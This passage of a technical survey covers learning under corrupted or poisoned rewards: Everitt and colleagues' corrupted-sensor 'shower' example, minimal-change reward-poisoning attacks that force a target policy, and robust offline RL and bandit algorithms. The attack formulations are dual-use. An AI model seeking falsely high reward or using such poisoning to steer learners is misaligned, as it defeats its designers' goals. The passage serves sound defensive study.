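Everitt and colleagues limit the number of states that can give false rewards. They don't limit how far the observed reward can differ from the true one, because the shower shows the maximum reward and may be worth nothing. The designers guarantee that some states are safe, such as those in the laboratory, and at most q of the remaining "risky" states give false readings.

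An agent can still do very badly. Suppose q = 2 and there are ten risky states with readings of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.0. The agent can move to any of them and stay there. An agent that trusts its sensor goes to the state that shows 1.0. But the sensor may have swapped the highest and lowest rewards, in which case the agent would earn 0.1 per step instead of 1.0. With n risky states, the loss per step can reach 1 − 1/n.

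A Bayesian agent that treats reward readings only as evidence, and maximises the expected true reward, has the same worst case for almost any prior. Once it has visited every state, it learns nothing from further visits, so it settles on the state with the highest expected true reward. In some world consistent with all its observations, that state has the lowest true reward.

Everitt and colleagues study quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. Suppose that 100 states are risky, at least half of them are truly worth 0.5 or more, and at most two readings are false. An agent that picks at random among the states with readings of at least 0.5 has at most a 2/52 chance, or about 4%, of picking one with a falsely high reading. Its expected true reward is at least 0.48 per step, whereas an agent that picks the state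 with the highest reading may get 0.01.

Richer feedback can remove the problem. An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the observed reward is too high, the agent gets no evidence against it. With what the paper calls decoupled feedback, an agent can also learn about the rewards of states it is not in, for example from an expert's actions or a supervisor's occasional careful evaluation. A robot in the kitchen might then learn that standing in the shower is worthless.

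Suppose an agent receives false information in at most one of two states, A and B. If it learns in both states that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, this must be true, since otherwise the agent would be receiving false information in both. An ordinary agent would see only the 0 in A and the 1 in B, so it could not rule out that both states are worth 0, or that both are worth 1.

In general, the agent can establish a state's reward if it can observe that reward from a safe state, or from more than 2q states (at least seven when q = 3), where a majority vote gives the right answer. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with such feedback can learn every true reward in a finite expected time, and that a Bayesian agent's average regret per step then tends to zero. Their bound on the learning time is very loose and assumes that the agent moves at random. With ten states, two actions and at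 most five expected steps between any two states, the bound is about 20 million steps.

The vote works because the corruption depends on where the agent is, not on the state being evaluated. That is plausible for a broken sensor. But a supervisor who always overrates the shower makes the same error wherever the agent is, so the vote will return the wrong value. The designers also have to supply q, just as most robust estimators need an upper limit on ε.

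### Attackers who change as little as possible

If the corruption is deliberate, assumptions about the attacker's aims can restrict what form it takes. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that will get the agent to adopt a particular target policy. The agent sees the complete table of poisoned rewards and knows the transition probabilities, but has no clean reward data.

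Let ρ(π, R) be the score of policy π under rewards R, which is its expected total reward with later rewards discounted, rescaled to the size of a single reward. The attacker replaces the true rewards R with the table R̂ that solves

minimise ‖R̂ − R‖₂ subject to ρ(π†, R̂) ≥ ρ(π, R̂) + m for every other deterministic policy π.

Here π† is the target policy, m is the margin by which it must win, and ‖R̂ − R‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An agent that trusts R̂ adopts π†. The defence is to solve

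max over π of min over R of ρ(π, R),

where R ranges over all the true reward tables that this attacker would have turned into R̂.

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) published a longer version under the same title, with an example that has one state and seven actions. The three actions that matter have true rewards of 10, 9 and 3. The attacker wants the action worth 3 to win by a margin of 1. The smallest change that achieves this is to show the agent rewards of 7, 7 and 8 instead.

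The tie is a clue because an attacker who minimises the changes never lowers a rival's reward further than the margin requires, so only actions exactly one point below the target can have had their rewards lowered. The smallest attack also adds to the target's reward exactly the total it takes from the rivals. The true rewards must therefore be 8 − a − b for the target and 7 + a and 7 + b for the rivals, where a and b are unknown but not negative.

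If the agent chooses each of the three actions with probability one third, a and b cancel, so its expected reward is 22/3, or about 7.33, whatever their values. Choosing only the rivals would guarantee 7. Choosing only the target has no guaranteed minimum reward, because a + b has no upper limit. The true optimum is 10, so the defence reduces the loss from 7 to 2.67.

In the general case, a linear program finds the best defence, which never scores lower under the true rewards than under the poisoned ones. The agent can compute the poisoned score, so it has a guaranteed minimum for its true score. In a four-state example, the true scores are 0.34 for the best policy, 0.03 for the defence and −0.42 for the target policy. The minimum that the agent could calculate beforehand is also 0.03.

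These results depend on what the agent assumes about the attacker. If the agent can't exclude an attacker who is indifferent to the size of the changes, any true rewards are possible and no policy has a guarantee. The guarantee can also fail if the attacker minimises only the largest single change, because smaller changes elsewhere don't increase that maximum. An agent that knows only that the attacker minimises one of a family of common measures, which includes the sum of absolute changes and the Euclidean distance above, can still protect itself by avoiding the target's actions. This guarantees 7 in the seven-action example. But Banihashem and colleagues show that finding the best defence for the whole family is NP-hard.

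The agent usually doesn't know the margin m either, so it assumes an upper limit. If the limit is too low, the agent fails to detect the attack and adopts the target policy. A high limit doesn't reduce the agent's reward if there was an attack. If there was none, and the rewards really are 8, 7 and 7, the agent gets 7.33 instead of 8. The agent can't tell which case it is in, because the table is the same in both.

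The defence was also weaker in simulations where random noise, added after the attack, hid some of the exact ties, although it still did better than no defence. The guarantee covers only the defence's own score, not whether it beats the target policy. Banihashem and colleagues prove that for some poisoned tables, there are possible true rewards under which the agent would have lost less by following the target policy.

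### Learning the margin over many rounds

An agent that faces such attacks repeatedly can learn which margin to assume if it gets some clean feedback. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies a game of T rounds. Each round has a new table of true rewards, and the attacker chooses a margin and poisons the table. The defender sees the poisoned table, assumes a margin and commits to a policy. It then learns the true score of that policy only.

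The defender can treat each candidate margin as an arm of a bandit and use Exp3, a standard algorithm that picks arms with good past scores more often. With k candidate margins, its regret over T rounds compared with the best fixed margin is of order √(T·k·log k). If the true rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, no defender can guarantee regret of lower order than √T, even one that sees the full true table and the attacker's strategy after every round.

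If the true tables are independent draws from a fixed distribution, this fuller feedback lets the defender reduce its regret to order log T against an attacker who never changes the margin. Against attackers who adapt by certain standard learning methods, the regret is of order T^(1/4) or T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

Using the poisoned tables has two advantages over learning from the true scores alone. The first is that the learner has fewer options to choose from. In a test with nine states and two actions, there were 20 candidate margins but 2⁹ = 512 deterministic policies. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the formula gives a regret of about 770 for 20 arms and 5,700 for 512. The second, more fundamental advantage is that the poisoned table is at least a distorted copy of the rewards in a new round, whereas past scores may carry no information about them.

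Nika and colleagues prove that a defender can have regret proportional to T if they ignore the current poisoned table, or if they use it without knowing which of two attack methods produced it. A defender with clean scores can therefore do without knowing the margin, but in this analysis they still need to know how the attacker works.

### A fixed dataset with one rare action

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must commit to a policy using only existing records, such as doctors' past decisions and their results, with no feedback on its own choices. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary inspect N records and replace up to εN of them.

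As with the poisoned coins, the adversary can concentrate on one rare case. If there are 100 equally common state-action pairs and ε = 1%, it can replace every record of one pair. Zhang and colleagues prove that the unavoidable loss is of order dHε, where H is the number of steps in an episode and d is the number of features describing a state and action (in a plain table, the number of pairs). In mean estimation, by contrast, the order of the lowest achievable error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions.

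Learning is much harder when ε is unknown. Zhang and colleagues show this for any algorithm whose loss on clean data shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. For every ε up to one half, there is an environment in which an adversary can make the algorithm lose at least 1/2, on a scale from 0 to 1, with probability at least 1/4. The proof uses two environments that yield the same dataset. The table shows them for a choice between two actions, with 10,000 records and ε = 1%.

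| | Clean environment | Corrupted environment |
|---|---|---|
| True mean reward of A | 1 | 0 |
| True mean reward of B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What the adversary does | nothing | changes 100 rewards for A from 0 to 1 |
| Records of A | 100 ones | 100 ones |
| Records of B | 4,950 ones, 4,950 zeros | 4,950 ones, 4,950 zeros |
| Best action | A | B |

An algorithm that does well on clean data must choose A, and in the corrupted environment this loses 0.5. It would not help to know that the adversary, if there is one, alters exactly 1% of the records. The missing fact is whether there is an adversary. (In a random sample, A may have more than 100 records, and then the adversary cannot alter them all. This is why the theorem does not claim that the algorithm fails every time.)

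The same construction gives smaller losses when A is less rare. When 300 of 500 records of A show a reward, A's true mean is 0.6 if the data are clean. If the adversary has altered 100 of those records, the true mean is 0.4, and choosing A loses 0.1.

An agent can guard against possible corruption in 1% of its data by being pessimistic. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value, and the penalty grows with the corrupted fraction ε and with the action's rarity in the data. Ignoring factors of d and H, the remaining loss relative to a reference policy is of order √(κε). In the tabular case, κ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under the reference policy to its frequency in the data.

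In the example, the policy "always A" has κ = 1/0.01 = 100, so the permitted loss √(κε) is 1 and the guarantee rules nothing out. For "always B", κ is about 1.01 and the permitted loss is about 0.1. The agent can satisfy the guarantee in both environments by choosing B. An adaptive algorithm would also have to satisfy it for ε = 0, where the permitted loss is zero and only A satisfies it. The loss from not knowing whether ε is 0 or 1% is therefore half the range of the rewards.

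Good data coverage removes this problem. If half of the records were about A, altering 1% of the dataset could move A's average by at most 0.02. An agent that picked the action with the higher average would lose at most 0.02, apart from sampling error, and would not need to know ε. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version in which the loss is proportional to ε/ξ, where ξ measures coverage. In a plain table, ξ is the frequency of the rarest pair of state and action. The algorithm can run without ε or ξ, as long as the robust regression method inside it does not require ε. But the guarantee gives no useful bound if ε exceeds ξ, so each action must appear in the data considerably more often than false records do.

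*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) later reduced the loss, making it proportional to the corruption level instead of to its square root. This result applies to a model where the corruption happens during data collection, and the data only have to cover one good policy. The algorithm still takes the corruption level as an input.

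### What the agent gains by experimenting

An agent that can try both actions can easily tell the two environments apart. If it chooses A in half of 10,000 rounds, an adversary who can corrupt 1% of the rounds can alter at most 100 of A's 5,000 rewards. A's observed average is then at least 0.98 if its true mean is 1, and at most 0.02 if its true mean is 0.

Zhang and colleagues contrast their impossibility theorem with an earlier result for this online setting. The natural policy gradient method improves a policy in small steps, using fresh experience from each version. It finds a policy whose loss is of order √(κε) without knowing ε, even if the adversary also corrupts the transitions between states. If κ = 4 and ε = 1%, the loss is 0.2, ignoring constants.

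The result requires an exploration policy that visits the states and actions a good policy would use. κ compares a good policy's choices with those of the exploration policy. With one state and two actions, alternating between the actions gives κ = 2. In a process with many steps, random choices may almost never reach the states that matter, so someone has to supply a better exploration policy. Without one, the best method known in 2021, which also did not need ε, tolerated only a corrupted share of order 1/√T, which is 1% for 10,000 rounds and 0.1% for a million.

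Experiments help here because the adversary can corrupt only a limited share of the rounds. They would not help the robot in the shower, whose sensor gives the same false reading on every visit.

### Decision processes that resist poisoning

Some decision processes are hard to attack even if the agent uses no defence. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) limited how much an attacker can change the reward at each step. They found a lower threshold for this limit, below which the attacker cannot force a chosen policy on the agent, and an upper threshold above which it can.

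Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, limit the total change over the whole run instead, as a corruption budget does in bandit problems. They study linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of the state and action. They call a process attackable, for a given target policy, if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of T episodes, with a total change that grows more slowly than T. (A no-regret learner is one whose average regret tends to zero, measured here on the rewards it sees.)

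They prove that a process is attackable exactly when some alternative set of linear rewards meets three conditions:

1. In every state that the target policy visits, its action is better than every other action by a positive margin, counting future rewards.
2. The rewards for the target policy's own actions are the true ones.
3. The parameters of the alternative rewards stay within the size limit that applies to the true ones.

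The second condition keeps the total change small, because the attacker has nothing to alter once the learner follows the target policy. But it can conflict with the first. Suppose a courier's reward is proportional to the number of parcels delivered, and route A delivers ten parcels and route B twenty. An attacker wants the courier to prefer A. Keeping the reward for A at its true value fixes the reward per parcel, so B must be worth twice as much as A, and no alternative rewards satisfy both conditions. If the learner's model had a separate parameter for each route, the reward for A would not constrain the reward for B, and the attacker could meet both conditions.

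Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the process intrinsically robust when no such rewards exist. They prove that in this case LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm without any defence, resists every attack whose total change grows more slowly than T. The protection comes from the algorithm's linear model, so a learner that ignores the linear structure may not have it. An attacker whose total change grows in proportion to T may still succeed.

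The authors also fitted linear approximations to more realistic environments. Environments whose approximations failed the conditions proved much harder to poison than those whose approximations met them, although the theorem guarantees nothing for the original, non-linear environments. Checking the second condition also requires knowing the true rewards of the target policy's actions. A designer with a trustworthy model of the process can check it in advance, but an agent that has seen only rewards that may be poisoned cannot.

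## 2018–2026: choosing between options when the amount of corruption is unknown

Bandit algorithms keep regret low by dropping options that look bad, so an adversary can do damage by making the best option look bad. The damage depends on whether the algorithm is given the corruption budget C and whether the adversary sees the algorithm's choice before altering the reward.

### A few hundred false reports

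The standard upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm scores each arm by its average reward plus a margin of √(8 log t/N), where t is the current round and N is the number of times it has tried that arm. It then chooses the arm with the highest score. The margin is wider for arms with fewer trials, so the algorithm returns to them from time to time.

Suppose a recommendation site uses UCB for a million visitors, and restaurant A pleases 40% of its diners while restaurant B pleases 60%. A competitor changes every favourable report on B to an unfavourable one. B's average is then 0, so the site sends visitors to B only while B's margin exceeds A's average of about 0.4. The site stops doing so after about 690 visits to B (8 × 13.8/0.4², where 13.8 is approximately log 1,000,000). By then the competitor has changed about 410 reports. Almost all the other visitors go to A, and about 200,000 fewer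 diners are satisfied.

Elimination algorithms are even easier to mislead. They permanently drop an arm when its average falls below another arm's by more than the sum of the two arms' margins. If an arm's margin after n trials is √(log T/n), 350 bad reports on B are enough to eliminate it.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) show in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* that UCB has a little protection. For large enough t, it has tried every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it has seen. They use this to prove that an adversary whose total changes are of lower order than log T cannot cause regret proportional to T. But log T grows so slowly that the result rules out only very small attacks.

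### Layers that run at different speeds

If the learner knows C, it can avoid dropping the best arm by adding C/n to each margin, because changes that total C can move an average of n rewards by at most C/n. But the wider margins make it slower to drop bad arms, even when nobody has altered any rewards, so its regret includes a term of order C on clean data too.

Lykouris and colleagues avoid this with random sampling. Suppose one copy of an elimination algorithm runs in a random 1% of rounds, and the adversary must fix the false rewards before the learner draws which copy will run. If C = 100, that copy receives only about one unit of corruption on average. Their algorithm, which does not know C, runs about log₂ T such copies, called layers:

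1. In each round, pick layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and give any leftover probability to layer 1.
2. Within that layer, choose the remaining arm that the layer has tried least often. If the layer has no arms left, use an arm from the lowest-numbered layer that has some.
3. Add the reward to that layer's averages only.
4. Drop an arm from the layer if its average is too far below another's, with margins of order √(log T/n) + log T/n.
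5. Drop the same arm from all lower-numbered layers, which run more often but are easier to mislead.

With C = 100, layer 7 runs in one round out of 128, so it receives less than one unit of corruption on average. With high probability, the total it receives is at most on the order of log T, which the second part of the margin covers. Layer 7 therefore keeps the best arm and eventually drops the others, and step 5 then corrects the faster layers.

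The correction is slow, however. Layer 7 needs order log T/Δ² trials to drop an arm with gap Δ, and it has to wait about 128 rounds for each of its turns. Until then, the faster layers may choose the bad arm almost every time. This delay multiplies the cost of learning by C. Ignoring logarithms, the regret is of order

KC · Σ 1/Δ(a),

where the sum runs over all arms a except the best. Without corruption it is of order Σ 1/Δ(a).

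### Epochs that give every arm another chance

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this product with a sum. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm. It works in epochs of increasing length and keeps an estimated gap for each arm, which starts at 1. Each epoch has four steps:

1. Plan a number of trials for each arm, proportional to 1/(estimated gap)².
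2. In each round, draw an arm at random, with probabilities in proportion to the planned trials.
3. At the end of the epoch, average each arm's rewards from that epoch alone.
4. Set each arm's new estimated gap to the distance between its average and a cautious estimate of the best average, but never below 2^(−m) in epoch m. Then discard the rewards.

An arm that appears to perform badly still gets some trials in every epoch, so a burst of fake reviews can't exclude it permanently. Suppose the adversary changes rewards by a total of C_m in an epoch of N rounds. Because the learner draws its arms at random, this shifts each arm's average by at most about 2C_m/N. The next epoch is at most 4K times as long, so the resulting loss in that epoch is of order K·C_m. With each later epoch, the effect of the old error shrinks eightfold while the minimum epoch length grows only fourfold, so the total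 loss stays of order K·C_m.

Adding up the regret from each epoch gives a total of order KC + Σ 1/Δ(a), again ignoring logarithms. With two arms, C = 100 and a gap of 0.01, the formula gives 300, compared with 20,000 for the layered algorithm. Both figures leave out large constants. At T = 1,000,000 and 99% confidence, the proof's settings require about 10,600 trials of each arm in the first epoch alone.

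No algorithm can avoid a loss of order C. Gupta and colleagues consider two arms, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives 1, and an adversary who swaps the two rewards with probability one half in each of the first 2C rounds. The rewards in those rounds carry no information about which arm is better, so the learner loses about C, even if it knows C. Gupta and colleagues also show that BARBAR's regret can reach order KC, but they leave open whether another algorithm could avoid the factor K.

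### An adversary who sees the choice

Both algorithms rely on a random draw that the adversary cannot see in advance. A competitor who intercepts reports after each visit knows which restaurant the site chose and alters only that restaurant's report. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this stronger adversary, and its C includes only changes to the rewards of the chosen arms.

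The attack needs especially little corruption against learners that do well on clean data. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any learner with regret R on clean data, an adversary with a budget of order R can make the learner's regret proportional to T. Wang and colleagues restate this result for ordinary bandits.

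To see why, suppose that a learner's regret is at most R on any clean data. In one clean world, restaurant A pleases 50% of diners and B pleases 40%. Each visit to B adds 0.1 to the regret, so the learner sends B at most 10R visitors on average. Now suppose that B really pleases 60%, but the adversary changes one in three of B's favourable reports to unfavourable. Again 40% of the reports on B are favourable, so the learner cannot tell this world from the clean one and still sends B at most 10R visitors on average. The adversary changes 20% of these visitors' reports, or at most 2R on average, and the learner loses about 0.1T − R by sending everybody else to A.

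With T = 1,000,000 and R = 1,000, about 2,000 altered reports lead to 99,000 fewer satisfied diners. An adversary who had to act before seeing the choice would need to prepare false reports on B in every round, which would take a budget of about 200,000.

A learner that knows C can again add C/n to each margin, which makes it explore more. Wang and colleagues prove that elimination with these wider margins has regret of order √(KT) + KC, up to logarithms, and that no algorithm can do better.

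The factor K is unavoidable here. Suppose one of K arms always gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, and the adversary changes the good arm's reward to 0 the first C times the learner tries it. The learner may have to try about half the arms C times each before it finds the good one. An adversary who acts before the learner chooses would have to change the good arm's reward in every round, so it would use up its budget after C rounds.

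### The square of C

When C is unknown, Wang and colleagues obtain regret of order √(KT) + KC². Their algorithm eliminates arms in phases, each twice as long as the last. It starts with an assumed corruption limit of about √T/K and later halves the limit each phase. Once the limit falls below the true C, the algorithm may drop the best arm.

With two arms, a rough calculation shows why the loss then grows with C². The assumed limit on corruption times the phase length is of order T, so the limit falls below C only in phases longer than about T/C. In a phase that long, corruption of C can change an arm's average reward by order C/(T/C) = C²/T. The surviving arm is therefore at most about C²/T worse than the best one, and over T rounds this adds up to a loss of order C².

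The result of He and colleagues shows that the C² term is necessary for algorithms of this type. Suppose a learner that does not know C guarantees regret of order √T + C^β. On clean data its regret is of order √T, so an adversary with a budget of order √T can make its regret proportional to T. For the guarantee to hold, (√T)^β must be at least of order T, so β ≥ 2.

The next table compares guarantees for two arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The third row is for a different algorithm, by Wang and colleagues, which runs copies of the elimination algorithm with different assumed values of C and uses a second bandit algorithm to choose among them. The last two rows use the known-C algorithm with a guessed limit.

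| What the learner does | Regret bound | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows C | √(KT) + KC | 1,600 | 3,400 |
| Lowers its assumed limit in phases | √(KT) + KC² | 21,400 | more than T |
| Chooses among copies | √(KC)·T^(2/3) | 141,000 | 447,000 |
| Assumes C is at most 700 | √(KT) + 700K | 2,800 | no guarantee |
| Assumes C is at most 5,000 | √(KT) + 5,000K | 11,400 | 11,400 |

At C = 1,000 the second bound is about two million. Since the rewards lie between 0 and 1, no learner can lose more than one million, so the bound is vacuous. A learner that knows C loses only about 3,400.

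At C = 100, assuming a limit of 700 gives a better guarantee than the phase algorithm does. Wang and colleagues still expect the phase algorithm to do better in practice when there is little corruption, and it did in their experiment on clean data.

The last row has a guarantee for both values of C, but its regret bound is 11,400 even if the data are clean. Against an adversary who sees the learner's choice, extra exploration works like Anscombe's insurance premium, because it adds regret on clean data but lets the learner withstand a larger attack. The C² result applies to learners with regret of order √T when there is no corruption. For learners with regret of order T^(2/3) in that case, the same argument rules out only powers of C below 3/2.

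Wang and colleagues also tested the algorithms with ten arms and 200,000 rounds. The layered algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues did poorly with a corruption budget of 6,000 and failed at 9,000. Of the algorithms that were not given C, only those that chose among copies still had regret growing more slowly than T at 9,000.

### Randomness in linear bandits

In a linear bandit, the expected reward is a linear function of d known features of the action. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the learner knows the corruption level C, the best regret over T rounds is of order d√T + dC against an adversary who sees the learner's choice, and d√T + √d·C against one who does not. With 100 features, the corruption term is ten times as large against the adversary who sees the choice.

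Only a randomised learner can benefit from facing the weaker adversary, because the adversary can predict a deterministic learner's choices and place all the corruption on the chosen action. Earlier algorithms fixed only how many times to try each action in a phase. Liu and colleagues' algorithm draws every action at random from a fixed distribution, and this small change gives the better rate.

He et al. had already matched the lower bounds for the stronger adversary up to logarithmic factors, whether or not C is known. Their method gives less weight to observations of actions the learner is still uncertain about, because a false reward does the most damage there. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) extends this weighting to non-linear models, such as those for click rates, but its main guarantee requires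 a known C.

### Removing C when the adversary acts first

Against the weaker adversary, a general method can remove the need to know C. The method, from Wei, Dann and Zimmert's *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), takes an algorithm that needs an upper limit on C and runs copies of it with limits of 1, 2, 4 and so on. Copies with higher limits run less often, so each receives only a small share of the corruption, as in the layered algorithm.

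The method then compares the copies' earnings. If a cautious copy earns more per round than a less cautious one, by more than the second copy's guarantee allows, the second copy's limit must be too low, and the method stops using that copy. (Lepski's method also tests small guesses against larger ones, but it compares estimates instead of earnings.) The resulting regret is of order √T + C, the same as when C is known, apart from logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. An adversary who sees each choice can defeat this sampling by concentrating the corruption on the rounds that matter.

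In the pricing problem of Castiglioni and Stradi, a seller learns only whether each buyer accepts the price. Not knowing the amount of corruption C still worsens the guarantee by a logarithmic factor, from log T to log² T, when the guarantee must fail with probability at most 1/T. The adversary decides whether to corrupt a round before the seller draws the price.

The proof compares two cases. In the clean case, every buyer values the product at 1/2, so each price above 1/2 loses a sale and costs the seller 1/2. In the corrupted case, the value is 1, but the adversary falsifies answers to make it look like 1/2. Suppose the adversary corrupts the first s rounds and then a random one in 20 of the next 20s rounds, so C = 2s. A seller who keeps the price at or below 1/2 during those 20s rounds loses at least 10s, or 5C. Lengthening that stretch while keeping C fixed makes this multiple as large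 as we like.

The seller can discover the truth only by posting a price above 1/2 in a round that the adversary has not corrupted. If the seller tries k such prices during the stretch, the probability that all of them fall on corrupted rounds is about 1/20^k. For T = 1,000,000, four tries leave a probability of 1 in 160,000, which is more than the permitted one in a million, so the seller needs at least five. In general, the number of tries must be of order log T. Since the seller doesn't know s, it must make that many tries in each of about log T successively longer stretches. When the data are clean, each try costs 1/2, so the total cost is of order log² T.

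Castiglioni and Stradi also give an algorithm that reaches this rate. It usually posts a price at or slightly below its estimate of the buyer's value, and occasionally one slightly above. If the buyer accepts the higher price, the estimate may be too low, so the algorithm collects new evidence.

### Random contamination and unbounded rewards

A corruption budget is less useful when rewards have no upper limit, because a single false reward of a billion would exceed any reasonable budget. Basu and colleagues instead use Huber contamination, which limits how often rewards are false but not how large the false rewards can be.

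Random contamination is easy to handle if all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Contamination then moves each arm's mean by at most ε, and Gupta and colleagues point out that ordinary elimination has its usual regret plus a term of order εT, even when ε is unknown. At ε = 1% and T = 1,000,000, εT is 10,000. If false rewards can be unbounded, the averages become useless.

Basu and colleagues' algorithm, HubUCB, therefore replaces the average in UCB with Huber's estimator and widens the margin to cover the bias that contamination can cause. The clean rewards may have heavy tails, but the user must supply ε and a bound on the clean rewards' variance. In *CRIMED*, Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) study normal rewards with known variance and a known ε below one half. As the number of rounds grows, their algorithm attains the lowest possible regret, including the exact constant.

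For normal rewards with standard deviation σ and ε = 5%, contamination can make two arms look identical if their clean means are up to about 0.13σ apart, twice the median's worst-case bias of 0.066σ. No algorithm can then tell the arms apart, and regret grows in proportion to T even if σ and ε are known. If the gap is larger, the medians of the contaminated rewards are always in the right order. An elimination algorithm could then find the best arm without knowing σ or ε, by comparing the medians using intervals based on the sorted observations. Knowing σ and ε still affects the size of the regret.

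The next table lists what the main algorithms require. Those with a corruption budget also use the horizon T.

| Algorithm | Adversary | Required of the clean rewards | Required about the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with wider margins | sees the choice | known range | upper limit on C |
| Layers (Lykouris and colleagues) | acts before the choice | known range | nothing |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | acts before the choice | known range | nothing |
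| Phases (Wang and colleagues) | sees the choice | known range | nothing |
| HubUCB (Basu and colleagues) | random contamination | bound on the variance | ε |
| CRIMED (Agrawal and colleagues) | random contamination | normal, known variance | ε |

### Paying for verified rewards

If the adversary can alter every reward, a learner that relies only on reported rewards cannot be protected. Rangi and colleagues let the learner pay for verification, such as an audit or a secure channel, to see the true reward of the arm it has just chosen. Their adversary sees each choice and can corrupt rewards without limit.

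Their simplest algorithm verifies every reward while it explores. Once it has identified the best arm with error probability at most 1/T, it chooses that arm in all remaining rounds and ignores the reports, so false rewards have no effect. Its regret is of order Σ log T/Δ(a), the same order as a good algorithm achieves on clean data, and the expected number of verifications is of order Σ log T/Δ(a)².

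For two restaurants and a million visitors, the required number of verified reports, ignoring constants, is about 350 if the gap is 0.2 and 35,000 if it is 0.02. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of visitors. Rangi and colleagues also prove that keeping regret of order log T requires at least order log T verifications. Their second algorithm, Secure-UCB, has the same guarantees without a separate exploration phase.

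The learner doesn't know the gap in advance, so a fixed verification budget may be too small. With B verifications spread over K arms, the learner cannot reliably detect gaps much smaller than √(K/B). If the adversary makes the unverified rewards uninformative, the learner may lose that much each round. Rangi and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is at least of order T√(K/B). For two arms and 1,000 verifications in a million rounds, this bound is about 45,000, ignoring constants.

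A limited verification budget is more useful when the adversary's budget is also limited. Rangi and colleagues added verification to BARBAR, which is designed for an adversary who acts before the learner chooses. For a fixed number of arms, the regret due to corruption is then of order C or T/√B, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. With a million rounds (T), 10,000 verifications (B) and C = 100,000, verification reduces this regret from order 100,000 to order 10,000. For an adversary who sees the learner's choice, they describe a similar improvement only when the learner knows C, and leave the case of unknown C open.

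## 2020–2026: choosing between options when the scale of rewards is unknown

Most bandit algorithms that resist corruption assume clean rewards lie between 0 and 1. Investment returns and insurance claims have no such limits. Even if nobody tampers with the figures, an investor who doesn't know how large gains can be may be unable to tell a poor fund from an excellent one whose rare large gains haven't come yet.

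Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi showed in *Bandits with heavy tail* that a learner can handle heavy-tailed rewards if it knows a moment order p between 1 and 2 and an upper bound u on the average of |reward|^p. One of their algorithms is a version of UCB that ignores rewards above a cut-off. For p = 2, the cut-off for an arm's n-th reward is √(u·n/log(1/δ)), where δ is the permitted failure probability. With u = 100, n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the cut-off is 85. If the average squared reward is actually 10,000, so that ordinary rewards are around 100, the algorithm discards most of them.

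When the algorithm is given correct values of p and u, an arm with gap Δ adds regret of order (u/Δ)^(1/(p−1))·log T, which is u·log T/Δ when p = 2. Later work studied how much of this guarantee still holds when the algorithm isn't given p and u.

### Why logarithmic regret requires a known scale

Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit algorithms*, proved that no algorithm can both work at every scale and keep logarithmic regret. Their proof applies Bahadur and Savage's rare-event argument to a learner that chooses how much data to collect.

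Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 1 and arm B always gives 0. A learner that makes no random choices then tries B a fixed number of times, say 10 log T in T rounds, which is 138 for a million rounds. Now suppose that B instead gives 200 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 2. With probability 0.99¹³⁸, or about 25%, all 138 tries give 0. The learner then sees the same rewards as before, so it chooses A in nearly every round and loses an average of 1 each time. Its expected regret is at least about 250,000 for a million rounds, and grows roughly as T^0.9. If B instead gives 20,000 with probability 0.01%, the regret grows roughly as T^0.999.

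Ashutosh and colleagues call an algorithm consistent over a class of distributions if its regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T, whichever distributions in the class the arms have. The example shows that a consistent algorithm cannot stop at c·log T tries for any constant c. The theorem covers the class of all bounded distributions and three wider classes, the widest containing every distribution with a finite moment of some order above 1. If an algorithm is consistent over one of these classes, its regret eventually exceeds any multiple of log T in every problem where the arms have different means, including problems with small, regular rewards.

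The general proof measures how hard two distributions are to tell apart by their Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(F, F′) = ∫ log(dF/dF′) dF.

By a standard result, a consistent algorithm must try an inferior arm at least about (log T)/d times, where d is the smallest divergence between the arm's distribution and any distribution in the class that would make it the best arm. If an arm is changed to return a value outside its original range with probability γ, the divergence between the old and new distributions is −log(1−γ), however large that value is. When the size of rewards has no limit, a large enough value can make any arm the best one even if γ is arbitrarily small, so d is zero.

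A known upper limit b prevents this because the learner can calculate how many tries are enough. In the example, B can only have a mean above 1 if it gives a reward of b with a probability of more than 1/b, so d is −log(1 − 1/b). For a million rounds, the learner must try B about 20 times if b = 2 and about 13,800 times if b = 1,000.

### A spread that is slightly too small

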